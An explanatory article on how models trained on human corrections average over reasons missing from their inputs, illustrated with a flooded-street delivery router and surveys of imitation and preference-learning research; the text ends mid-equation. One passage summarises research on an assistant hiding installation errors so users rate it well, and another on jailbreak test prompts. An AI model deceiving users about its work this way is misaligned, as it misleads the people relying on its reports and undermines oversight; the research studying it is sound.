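# Learning from human corrections whose reasons lie outside the model's inputs

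## Corrections whose reasons the model cannot see

People who work with a machine-learning model often overrule it. A driver ignores the suggested route, or a doctor crosses out a computer's diagnosis. Developers collect these corrections and train the next version of the model on them, because the person presumably knew better. Often the person did, but for a reason that isn't in the model's inputs. The model then learns from the correction without the reason, and the rule it learns can be wrong in several ways.

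Suppose a delivery company's routing model proposes River Street for a van's morning round. The driver finds the street flooded and takes a longer route by the hill. The company's log records the address, the hour and the route the van took, but not the flood. Anyone who reads the log a month later will see that the driver rejected the shorter route on what looks like an ordinary morning.

Real delivery logs have the same gap. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the records of 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Each record gives the depot, the date and departure time, the van's capacity, the approximate coordinates of the stops, the order in which the driver visited them, and the size and delivery window of the packages. No field records the state of the road. The closest is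 the transit time between two stops, but this is an average over past trips, so a single flooded morning would hardly change it. Amazon Science's *Winning Last Mile Challenge team addresses problem of combining mathematical routes* lists road blockage among the real-time information that drivers have and routing models do not capture.

### The terms

A *correction* is a human's change to, or rejection of, a model's output. The *input*, X, is everything the model receives when it must act, which for the router is the address and the hour. The *expert action*, A, is what the expert did or said should be done, as recorded in the training data. In the router example, it is the detour. The *hidden reason*, U, is a fact that led the expert to make the correction but is not in the input, in this case the water. The *outcome*, Y, is what happened afterwards that can be used to judge the decision,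 such as when the parcels arrived.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tie these quantities together in two equations. With A for the expert's prediction, they read:

Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

A = g(X, U) + ε₂

The function f describes how the world produces outcomes, and g describes how the expert decides. The two ε terms are random noise that averages to zero. A researcher can observe X, Y and A, but never U. The correction is worth learning from because the same U appears in both equations. The water slows the van and also makes the driver turn back. If a driver instead avoids River Street because a former landlord lives there, U affects A but not Y, so the detour provides no information about deliveries.

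*Training on corrections* means adjusting the model so that its output for a given input moves towards what the expert did or preferred. Methods differ in how literally they take the expert. The robotics method *BEE* (2026) stores the robot's proposed movement, ã, beside the human's corrected movement, aᴴ, and trains a model to predict the difference, Δ = aᴴ − ã, as a bell curve whose centre depends on the robot's state and the proposal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives comparisons between better and worse behaviour from when and how a person intervenes, without assuming that the corrected movement was the best one available. Neither method recovers a reason that is missing from the model's inputs. In *BEE*, for example, anything the operator noticed beyond the state and the proposal cannot affect the predicted correction.

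### Five kinds of reason

Several quite different situations produce a correction that looks unexplained in the log.

| Case | In the routing example | Is the reason in the input? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded fact | The street is under water and nobody logs it | No | A new field or data feed |
| Perception without a sensor | The driver feels the road surface give under the wheels | No | A new instrument, or the driver's own report |
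| Unstated preference | The driver dislikes reversing out of dead ends and has never told anyone | No | Asking the person |
| Missing feature | A dashboard camera sends the router a picture of the water, but the router only counts the cars in it | Yes | Changing what the model computes |
| Tacit knowledge | From the same picture a veteran driver can tell that the street will be slow, but not how | Yes | Many examples |

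Unrecorded facts and missing sensors are easy to confuse because both leave the model without relevant information, but unrecorded facts are easier to supply. A dispatcher could quickly add a tick-box for flooding. It is much harder to design one for what a doctor learns by talking with a patient, or for what a scout learns by watching an athlete play. Alur and colleagues give the doctor and the scout as examples, and note that such information can be difficult or even impossible to encode in a form that an algorithm can use.

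An unstated preference is a fact about the person, so a correction that is right for one user can be wrong for another. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan, which nothing in the request indicated. The researchers wanted only feedback that would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model they used to sort the cases put 47.9% in that group. The rest need not all be matters of taste, but clearly much feedback does not apply across users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) identifies expertise as one source of the difference: experts want technical depth and little background, while novices want the background, so the two can correct the same answer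 in opposite ways and both be right about what they need.

A model may receive the cue behind a correction but lack a feature for it. A *feature* is a quantity the model can compute from its input and use in its decision. For example, a router that reduces each picture to a count of cars has no feature for water. Robots have the same limit. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work which argues that a human's correction may reflect a goal the robot cannot represent, and may mislead the robot if it takes the correction at face value.

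Whether a cue is usable depends on the model as well as the data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in chatbot answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect. They gave two language models the same questions and faulty answers, and asked them to improve the answers without any hint. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the errors and the smaller one 42.7%.

### Tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, or even while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we recognise a face, we attend to the whole face (*focal* awareness) while relying on its details (*subsidiary* awareness). Because we use the details only as clues to the whole, we often cannot list them when asked.

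Diagnosis was one of Polanyi's examples. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a student has to learn to recognise it at the bedside. Four years later, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) described medical students who struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. The students have the same film as their teacher but lack the training to read it, and extra information about the patient would not make up for that.

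The same article describes an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when questioned. A machine that logged the syllables and the reactions would have all the information it needed to identify them with a simple tally.

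A missing feature and tacit knowledge are not strictly outside the input, so they need different remedies from information that was never recorded. If the clues are in the picture, a new sensor wastes money, and an expert asked to explain may give no answer or a confident wrong one. Examples are more likely to help. A column in Communications of the ACM makes this point about face recognition, where nobody could write down the rules and progress came once labelled data became plentiful. For a missing feature, an engineer must first change what the model computes, since a router that only counts cars will not improve after ten thousand pictures of floods. For the unlogged flood, neither more examples nor a larger model will help, because wet and dry mornings have the same X.

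Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be made at least partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and paying attention to the details makes the knowledge more explicit, though it may spoil the performance for a while. Tacit knowledge can also rest on clues that the model does not receive. Polanyi mentions the doctor who taps a patient's chest and interprets the sound and the feel of it together. A model that receives only the X-ray has neither, and the doctor cannot fully explain the judgement. This combination of missing inputs and incomplete explanation is probably the hardest to repair.

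Writers on routing use the word "tacit" more loosely. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) uses "tacit knowledge" to mean drivers' first-hand familiarity with an area and its customers, much of which a driver could presumably describe if asked.

### Noise, habit and the reverse problem

A hidden reason is different from a slip, such as the driver meaning to accept River Street but hitting "reject" with a wet thumb. That slip is part of ε₂ in the equations. It has no connection with the street or the weather, and over many records such slips tend to cancel out. Detours around a flood do not cancel out, because they were right on wet mornings and would have been wrong on dry ones. The result of training on this mixture depends on the penalty for each mistake.

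Noise and hidden reasons can overlap. Alur and colleagues cite a finding that judges in Louisiana give longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team loses unexpectedly, and they count the effect as noise. But the loss influenced the judges and is not in the case file, so it also meets the definition of a hidden reason, even though it is a bad reason.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) goes further, defining *hidden context* as any information that affects people's feedback but is not given to the model. The paper shows that even purely random error fits this definition, because a person's momentary liking for an option a can be written as μ(a) + z(a), where μ is the settled liking and z is a random draw that the model never receives. This definition is mathematically convenient but too broad for someone deciding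 what to do about a pile of corrections, because it groups causes that can be investigated, such as a flood, with random slips, such as those caused by a wet thumb, that have no reason behind them to find.

Corrections may also come from habit. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) studied 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers favour the nearest next stop, even when a longer hop would save time over the whole route. This preference is too regular to be noise, and a router already has the distances that explain it. Whether the model can see the reason for a correction therefore doesn't settle whether the correction is good.

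The human can also see less than the model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can send the error messages somewhere the user never looks. The user compares two logs and prefers the clean one, which hides a failed installation.

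The user infers what happened from what is visible, and rates the assistant by the value expected under that belief instead of the true value. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings yields an assistant that appears to perform better than it does, or sacrifices some true value to make a good impression, or both. In the routing example, the router would have a reading from a river gauge and send the van over the hill, but the driver, seeing dry tarmac, would insist on River Street and get stuck halfway down it. More corrections like that would train the router to disregard its gauge. The remedy in this case is to show the driver more information, whereas in the case of the unlogged flood it is to give the router more.

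### Two hard cases

Suppose a radiologist who has met the patient overrules a model that received only a chest X-ray. The radiologist may have remembered last month's image, noticed how the patient was breathing, and disliked the look of a faint shadow without being able to say why. The earlier image and the breathing are hidden reasons, but the shadow is in the model's input. The five cases therefore classify reasons rather than corrections, and a single correction can involve more than one case.

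The earlier image may be stored in the hospital's archive and still be hidden from the model, because X includes only what the model receives. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of material as contextual information, which includes the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. Radiologists usually have this information, and it improved diagnoses in the paper's experiment, but logistics and privacy law make it difficult to obtain for training.

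Radiologists compare an image with earlier ones and write phrases such as "new from prior exam" in their reports. Models trained on those reports without the earlier images learn to write the phrases anyway. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, traced this fault to the training data. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reports such references in 43.0% of the texts its model generated. Removing the sentences from the training reports cut the invented references by 99.8% but lowered a score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, instead supplied the earlier studies and other clinical context, which reduced invented content and improved the reports.

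The outcome Y is harder to establish in this case. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and they used the combined assessments of five experienced radiologists as their standard. Y is therefore an expert judgement too, and a correction is right if other experts would have agreed with it.

The other hard case is a reviewer who rejects a chatbot's answer because it recommends a competitor's product, which the company does not allow, although nobody ever wrote the rule down. The rule influenced the reviewer and is not in the input, so it technically meets the definition of a hidden reason. However, the policy is in force every day. If all reviewers apply it, the rejection follows from the text of the answer, and a model can learn to leave out competitors' products without anyone stating the rule. The flood is different because River Street is under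 water on some mornings and dry on others while the address and the hour stay the same. A lack of parking is like the policy, since it is a constant problem at a given address and the address is in the log.

Once the policy varies, it has the same effect as a flood. For example, only half the reviewers may have heard of it, or management may drop it while the old rejections stay in the training set. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a real dataset with this structure, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which one part compares chatbot responses for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. If a developer pools the two parts without labelling them, the standard used for each comparison becomes hidden context.

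Whether a rejection is correct also depends on whose outcome counts. A customer who would have been better off with the competitor's product got a worse answer, but the rejection was still correct by the company's standard. Hundreds of rejections are also a slow way to convey a policy the reviewer could state in one sentence. The column in Communications of the ACM compares this to joining a company and refusing advice on its standard operating procedures in order to work them out by observation. Here the company can write the policy down and include it in the model's input.

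## Why a model that cannot see the reason learns an average

River Street floods on 20% of mornings, and only on those mornings does the driver take the hill road instead. Out of every 100 log entries for the same address and hour, 20 therefore record the detour and 80 the direct route. X is the same in all 100, so the router must give the same answer for each. Its best prediction of the log is "detour, with probability 0.2", which matches how often the driver takes the detour but does not identify the mornings when it happens.

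The same happens with any hidden reason. Let p(a | x, u) be the probability that the expert takes action a when the input is x and the hidden reason is u, and let q(a | x) be the probability that the model gives to that action. The model's probability has no u in it. The usual objective for a model that outputs probabilities, which Liu sets out in *Imitation Learning*, is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the average of −log q(A | X). Ideal training then works out as follows:

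1. Take all the records with one input x. The hidden reason varies among them, and it has the value u in a share p(u | x) of them.
2. The model must use the same q(a | x) for all these records, so only the overall frequency of each action affects its loss. That frequency is p̄(a | x) = Σᵤ p(u | x) · p(a | x, u), which is the expert's behaviour averaged over the hidden reason.
3. The loss for this input is −Σₐ p̄(a | x) log q(a | x). By a standard result, Gibbs' inequality, it is smallest when q(a | x) = p̄(a | x).

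*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this *policy averaging* (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Its proof assumes that the model can represent any function of its input and that training reaches the minimum, so neither a larger model nor a longer log would change the result. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls an expert "inimitable" if its actions depend on information the learner lacks.

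The model averages over the hidden reason *given the input*. If the log also recorded rainfall, the router would learn one detour rate for wet nights and another for dry ones, and rainfall would serve as a partial proxy for the flood.

### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

A trained router still predicts the log imperfectly, and the remaining error has two possible sources. The router may not have reached the average yet, which more training can fix. The rest of the error comes from the expert acting on something the router never receives. The size of this second part is how much better someone could predict the expert's action A if they knew the hidden reason U as well as the input X. This quantity is the *conditional mutual information* between A and U given X, written I(A;U|X).

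Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove the split for language models, and it holds generally. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], which measures how far the probabilities q are from p and is zero only when they match. Averaged over inputs and hidden reasons,

E[D(p(·|X,U) ‖ q(·|X))] = E[D(p̄(·|X) ‖ q(·|X))] + I(A;U|X)

This follows from writing log(p/q) as log(p/p̄) + log(p̄/q) and averaging each term. The first average is the mutual information by definition, and it doesn't contain q, so changing the model doesn't affect it. The second is the distance between the model and the averaged expert, which training can bring to zero.

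On River Street, someone who knows only that the driver detours on 20% of mornings has an uncertainty of −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits about today's route. Knowing whether the street is under water would remove all of that uncertainty, so the floor is the full 0.72 bits. A router that gives each route a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and training can remove at most 0.28 bits of it. If the driver also sometimes hit the wrong button, those slips would add to the log loss, and knowing about the water would not reduce the added amount.

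Yang and colleagues observed the floor in practice. They used one language model as both teacher and student, and gave only the teacher a reference solution. The divergence between the two fell in the first few training steps, then levelled off near its starting value. The divergence kept falling when they used a separate teacher that saw the same input as the student. With the shared model, the student's accuracy on validation problems peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the student increasingly referred to a solution it didn't have, which is known as leakage.

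They attribute the decline to individual records, which keep changing the model after it has reached the average. In the router's case, a flooded morning pushes the model's score for the detour up in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a dry morning pushes it down in proportion to 0.2. Since dry mornings are four times as common, these pushes balance on average. But training processes only a few records at a time, so the model never fully settles, and over many steps the remaining changes can make it worse.

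The floor tends to matter most where the student most needs help. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued partial solutions that had gone wrong. It reached a right answer in 77% of cases when it was shown the correct solution and in 37% when it was not. An empty reference gave 37% and an unrelated one 32%, so the gain came from the content of the solution. On partial solutions that were going well, seeing the correct solution added only 4 percentage points. The paper's analysis predicts that copying the teacher at the difficult points can leave the student less certain than before.

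### What copying costs on River Street

The loss measures how well the model predicts what the driver does, but the company cares about travel time. Suppose that driving into the water adds 60 minutes, the detour adds 10, and taking River Street on a clear morning adds none.

| Policy | Dry morning (80%) | Flooded morning (20%) | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, who sees the water | 0 | 10 | 2 |
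| Copy the driver's frequencies: detour at random, 20% of the time | 2 | 50 | 11.6 |
| Copy the driver's commonest action: always River Street | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Always detour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check the street first (1 minute), then choose | 1 | 11 | 3 |

The driver does very well, and an exact statistical copy of the driver does almost six times as badly. The copy makes as many detours as the driver, but most of them fall on dry days, and it drives into the water on four out of five flooded mornings.

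A router that detours with probability q, whatever the weather, takes 12 − 2q minutes on average, so the best policy that doesn't check is to detour every time. Detouring 99% of the time takes 10.02 minutes on average but has an imitation log loss of about 5.3 bits, compared with 0.72 for the copy, and a router that never takes River Street has an infinite loss. A developer who chose between routers by how well they predict the drivers would therefore choose the copy over a faster router.

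"Always detour" isn't a safe rule in general either. A flood adds 60 minutes to the trip and the detour adds 10, so always detouring is better than always taking River Street only if the street floods on more than one morning in six. If it flooded on 10% of mornings, always taking River Street would add 6 minutes on average, and always detouring would add 10. The choice depends on both the frequency of detours and how much time a mistake adds, but the log contains only the frequency.

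In the row for checking first, the router might ask someone at the depot to look at a traffic camera, which takes a minute. This policy averages 3 minutes, only one more than the driver. The driver already sees the water and has no reason to check, so no record shows anyone checking. The averaged expert therefore gives checking a probability of zero, and so does the ideal copy. More records from the same drivers would not change that.

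### Averages of movements, and logs that hold only corrections

A model that copies action frequencies at least outputs actions that someone took, but a model that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, may output an action that no one took. Liu gives squared error as the training objective for models that output a single action, and predicting the mean minimises squared error.

Suppose a tree has fallen across the middle of a road. Half the drivers pass one metre to its left and half one metre to its right, depending on which verge looks firmer, but the model cannot see the verges. If it predicts "one metre left", its squared error is 0 for half the records and 4 for the rest, an average of 2. If it predicts "straight ahead", its squared error is 1 for every record. Training therefore favours driving straight into the tree, even though every driver went around it.

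A model that outputs probabilities for several possible movements avoids this collision, because it can assign a probability of one half to each side of the tree and then pick one. This works if either side will do, but it doesn't solve the flood example, where both routes are sensible and the difficulty is knowing which one to take today.

The contents of the log also affect the average. Many systems store a trip only if the driver rejected the suggested route. On River Street, such a log contains only detours, so the ideal copy detours every morning. The loss floor is then zero because every recorded action is the same, and training appears to have gone perfectly. At a flood rate of 20%, always detouring happens to be the best policy available without checking for a flood. At 5%, drivers would lose 10 minutes a trip by detouring, compared with an average of 3 on River Street. For the model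 to learn the right frequency, the company would have to keep the trips on which drivers accepted the route.

### The imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues use *imitation gap* for any difference between the expert's policy and the one the student learns by copying it. For choosing a router, a more useful measure is how much longer the copied policy takes than the best policy given what the student sees. On River Street, that difference is 1.6 minutes if the router can only choose a route (11.6 − 10), and 8.6 minutes if it can also check (11.6 − 3). The driver's 2 minutes is the wrong benchmark because no policy can match it without seeing the water.

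The gap can be far larger. In Weihs and colleagues' *Poisoned Doors* example, an agent chooses among four doors. One has a combination lock and always gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the other two give −2, and the rewards move every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. An agent that imitates the expert but can't see behind the doors opens one of the three at random and averages −0.67. Its best policy would be to learn the combination and get 1, but the expert never uses the lock.

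In another example, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the student sees only the few squares around itself. The expert walks straight to the goal. Because the goal is equally often on the left and on the right, a student that copies the expert steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. It would do better to pick a direction, keep to it, and turn back if it was wrong. Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with teachers who saw different distances. Students did nearly as well as possible with teachers who saw as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. The teachers who saw furthest were not always the worst, which the researchers attributed to the way the student's own movements change its training data.

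That last point can determine whether a student learns anything. *PAST* (2026) contains a proof in which a student must write a string of T binary digits and succeeds only if all the digits are equal. The untrained student chooses each digit at random, with equal probability. The teacher knows the last digit of the string the student has just written and recommends that digit at every position. A teacher that writes its own string by this rule succeeds every time. But the student sees only the digits so far, and can't predict the last digit from them. Averaged over both possibilities, the teacher recommends each digit with equal probability, which is what the student already does, so training changes nothing. With ten digits, the student still succeeds only about once in 500 attempts. It could have succeeded every time without knowing the last digit in advance, by writing either digit first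 and repeating it. It would have learned to do this by training on strings the teacher wrote, because every digit in those strings matches the first.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, has the student copy the expert only where copying can work. Elsewhere the student uses *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and keeping those that lead to high rewards. ADVISOR trains an auxiliary model purely to imitate the expert from the student's observations. Where this model confidently reproduces the expert's action, the expert is evidently using information that the student has, so the student copies. Where it fails, the student relies on rewards. The weight on copying is w = e^(−αd), where d is the divergence between the expert and the auxiliary model, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

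One of the experiments used a dark maze with lava. The student can turn on the light, but the expert knows the map and never turns it on, so using the light is like checking River Street. The scores below are for the best of ten random settings of each type of method, and 1 is the highest average score an agent without the expert's knowledge could get.

| Training method | Poisoned Doors | Lava maze, lit | Lava maze, dark until switched on |
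|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Copying combined with rewards, in sequence or in a fixed mix | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

In the lit maze, where the student can see what the expert's route depends on, copying the expert is nearly enough and ADVISOR adds little. ADVISOR matters in the other two columns. Training first on the expert and then on rewards is common, but in Poisoned Doors it is worse than training on rewards from scratch, because the student must first unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors.

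ADVISOR also did well in realistic 3D homes, but its advantage was less consistent. When the task was to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of trials and the best alternative in 79.0%. When the task was to find a named type of object, ADVISOR led early in training, but by the end it succeeded in 29.9% of trials, compared with 31.6% for training with rewards alone.

ADVISOR has two drawbacks for a delivery company. First, the router would have to try bad routes and observe the consequences, which could mean sending vans into floodwater. A simulator could help, but only if it included the floods. Second, Weihs and colleagues note that two situations can look identical to the student and still get different weights. On River Street, with α = 1, the weight on copying would be 0.8 on dry mornings and 0.2 on flooded ones. The driver's corrections would therefore count least as examples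 to copy, and the router would have to learn from rewards what they could have taught it. The paper's appendix proposes averaging the divergence over all situations that look alike, which would remove this imbalance.

### When an expert's advice is enough

Copying can work even when the expert knows more than the student. If the hidden reason never changes the expert's choice, the floor is zero and the copy is exact. If it does change the choice but either choice would do, as with the two sides of the fallen tree, copying how often the expert makes each choice is harmless. Copying can also work if the student gets the missing fact before it has to act, because the fact is then part of X. A router with a camera at the turn-off could copy the driver perfectly if the driver also decided there.

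*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the general question. It calls an expert *impossibly good* if no learner with less information could reproduce the expert's behaviour. The learner must then aim for the best policy that uses only what it can see, and the paper sets out criteria the expert must meet for a learner to find that policy from the expert's advice alone. The River Street driver shows why these criteria are needed, because the driver's advice is correct every morning but never includes checking the camera.

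For experts that don't meet the criteria, Walsman and colleagues propose ELF Distillation, short for Explorer Learning from Follower. Like ADVISOR, it uses the environment's rewards as well as the expert. It outperformed several strong baselines in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and in Vizdoom, which uses the 3D world of the video game Doom.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) attributes the problem to states that the learner cannot tell apart but that call for very different expert actions. It also gives a sufficient condition for copying to work. Walsman and colleagues' criteria are necessary ones, so they can rule an expert out but can't guarantee that copying it will succeed.

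Another approach is to change the expert. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a paper on language-model agents, derives a guarantee on the student's performance that starts from the expert's performance and subtracts a penalty for how far the expert is from anything the student could do. Giving the expert more hidden information improves its performance but also tends to increase the penalty. The paper therefore defines a *constrained privileged expert*, which stays as close as it can to the fully informed expert while remaining within a set distance of an uninformed one. The student can follow this expert's advice, although it is worse than the fully informed expert's.

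Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues go further in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* and hide some of the task's information from the human demonstrator. The demonstrator then has to explore, so the demonstrations include exploration. A delivery company could ask its drivers to plan the round from the depot, without having seen the street. Some of them would phone ahead or look at the camera, and the log would include these checks for the first time. The company would lose a little time on those mornings but gain examples that the router can use.

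Both approaches change the expert's behavior. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* keeps the teacher unchanged and has the student query it selectively, or restart from points in a task where it can still recover.

### Preferences and the Borda count

Developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons of responses have no expert action to copy, so they fit a model that gives each response a score, or *utility*, that accounts for the comparisons. The standard assumption is that people prefer a to b with probability e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b)), where û is the learned score. If the comparisons depended on a hidden reason, the scores must average over it in an unusual way.

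Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an option drawn at random from the list, where drawing the option itself counts as half. Training stops when changing any one score no longer lowers the loss. At that point, each option's total predicted wins against all its opponents equal its total wins in the data, apart from a small correction for regularisation, which discourages large scores. An option with more total wins therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

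As a test, suppose that each morning drivers who know whether River Street is flooded compare the three options in pairs and always prefer the quicker one. On dry mornings they prefer River Street to checking, and checking to the detour. On flooded mornings the order is reversed.

| Option | Comparisons it wins | Borda count | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Street | 80% against each of the others | 0.7 | 12 |
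| Check first | 80% against the detour, 20% against River Street | 0.5 | 3 |
| Detour | 20% against each of the others | 0.3 | 10 |

Preference learning ranks the worst option first because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. The one minute that checking wastes on a dry morning therefore counts as much as the 49 minutes it saves on a flooded one.

If the drivers reported minutes instead, the company could fit them by least squares, and the router would learn the average minutes for each option and choose to check. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of regression recovers the expected utility of each option. Squared error failed for steering around the tree because averaging left and right sends the car into the tree, but it works here because an average of minutes is meaningful.

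The ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair, so the error can't be blamed only on River Street being quickest on most mornings. In an example from the paper, option a is worth 10 in 60% of cases and nothing otherwise, b is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 otherwise, and c is always worth 2. Their average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. People prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 90% of the time, so the majority favours the better option in each comparison. The Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33. The model ranks b first because b's large margin over c raises its count above a's.

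No algorithm that uses only comparisons can fix this in general. Suppose option a is always worth 0, and b is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half. People who can see b's value choose each option half the time, and b is better on average. If b were instead worth 1 or −3, they would still choose each half the time, but a would be better on average. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must get one case wrong.

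The damage is limited when the hidden reason acts much like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks options by their expected utility if the hidden context shifts each option's value independently, with the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. An annotator's mood may roughly fit these conditions, but a flood doesn't, because it adds an hour to River Street and nothing to the detour.

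Another problem is that annotators, like voters under the Borda rule, can gain by misreporting their preferences. A driver who wants River Street to win and sees checking as its main rival could rank checking below the detour every morning.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that something outside the input affects how people judge that option. The method also computes r², the share of the variation in scores across the whole dataset that the visible input explains.

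They tested it on the Anthropic data, which mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. For the version with means and variances, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data shows that both versions detected the mixture, although neither was given any information about it. However, 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, so a developer needs something to compare the figure with.

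The researchers then collected 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of prompts. The two distributional models did slightly worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when the researchers ranked responses by their mean scores. Ranking each response by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, which penalises responses that people judge very differently, cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, so the improvement came from using the range cautiously. With this ranking, the distributional models were 66.4% and 66.2% accurate on ordinary questions of helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A standard model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher for only 3.7% of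 prompts, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and most in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, so models could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Their results are therefore good evidence that the method can find a hidden reason, but weaker evidence about how much a hidden reason affected the original dataset. GPT-3.5 also agreed with the original labels only 63% of the time when it used the same standard, although the researchers report that this is similar to the agreement between human annotators and researchers.

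Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate range for each option ignores *persistent annotator identity*, the fact that the same person, with the same hidden reason, makes many of the judgements. Suppose half the drivers have tall vans and half have small ones. Streets A and B are each worth +1 to the tall vans and −1 to the small ones, and street C is the reverse. Every street then has the same range of scores, half +1 and half −1. But a route along A and B gives the tall vans +2 and the small ones −2, while a route along B and C gives both groups 0. A model that stores only a range for each street cannot tell the two routes apart. This matters when a model makes a sequence of choices. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that it is not an issue when the model makes a single choice, as in much chatbot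 training.

Their alternative, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, keeps a set of scoring rules and aims to include the right one for each group, without labels showing who belongs to which group. It starts with random candidate rules, shuffles the recorded preferences and goes through them in order, discarding candidates that contradict each preference unless none would remain. The survivor joins the next generation, and the process repeats with new shuffles and small random changes. Because each shuffle puts different preferences first, groups with conflicting preferences each get their own candidates. The paper reports that the method outperformed strong baselines in grid worlds, simulated robotics and language-model tests.

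Such a set of scoring rules is useful if the hidden reason varies from driver to driver, since a few choices by a new driver can show which rule fits. But the flood depends on the day, so the method could at best produce one rule that favours River Street and another that favours the hill, and the router would still have no input showing which one to use today.

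## Visible variables that replace the hidden reason

So far, nothing in the router's input has varied with the flood. Suppose the company now adds the tide table to that input. River Street runs beside a tidal river. The tide is high on 25% of mornings, and the street floods on 80% of those mornings and on no others, so it still floods on 20% of mornings overall.

The tide is a *proxy*, a visible variable that varies with the hidden reason and that the model can use in its place. After training on the driver's corrections, the router predicts a detour with probability 0.8 at high tide and 0 at low tide. With the tide as an input, the log loss that training cannot remove falls from 0.72 bits to 0.18. If the router picks the more likely route each morning, it detours at every high tide. These detours add 10 minutes on a quarter of mornings, or 2.5 minutes per morning on average, half a minute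 more than the driver's detours add.

### How a proxy takes over

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the tide has an arrow to the water on the street, and the water has arrows to the driver's choice of route and to the delivery time. The delivery time also depends on the route. No arrow runs directly from the tide to the choice of route, because a driver who finds the street dry at high tide goes straight on. But the router's inputs include the tide and not the water, so it links the tide to the detour.

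Statisticians call the resulting error *omitted-variable bias*, and for a linear model it has an exact formula. Let T be the tide (1 if high, 0 if low), U the water and A the detour, and leave out constants:

A = βT + γU + noise

U = δT + remainder

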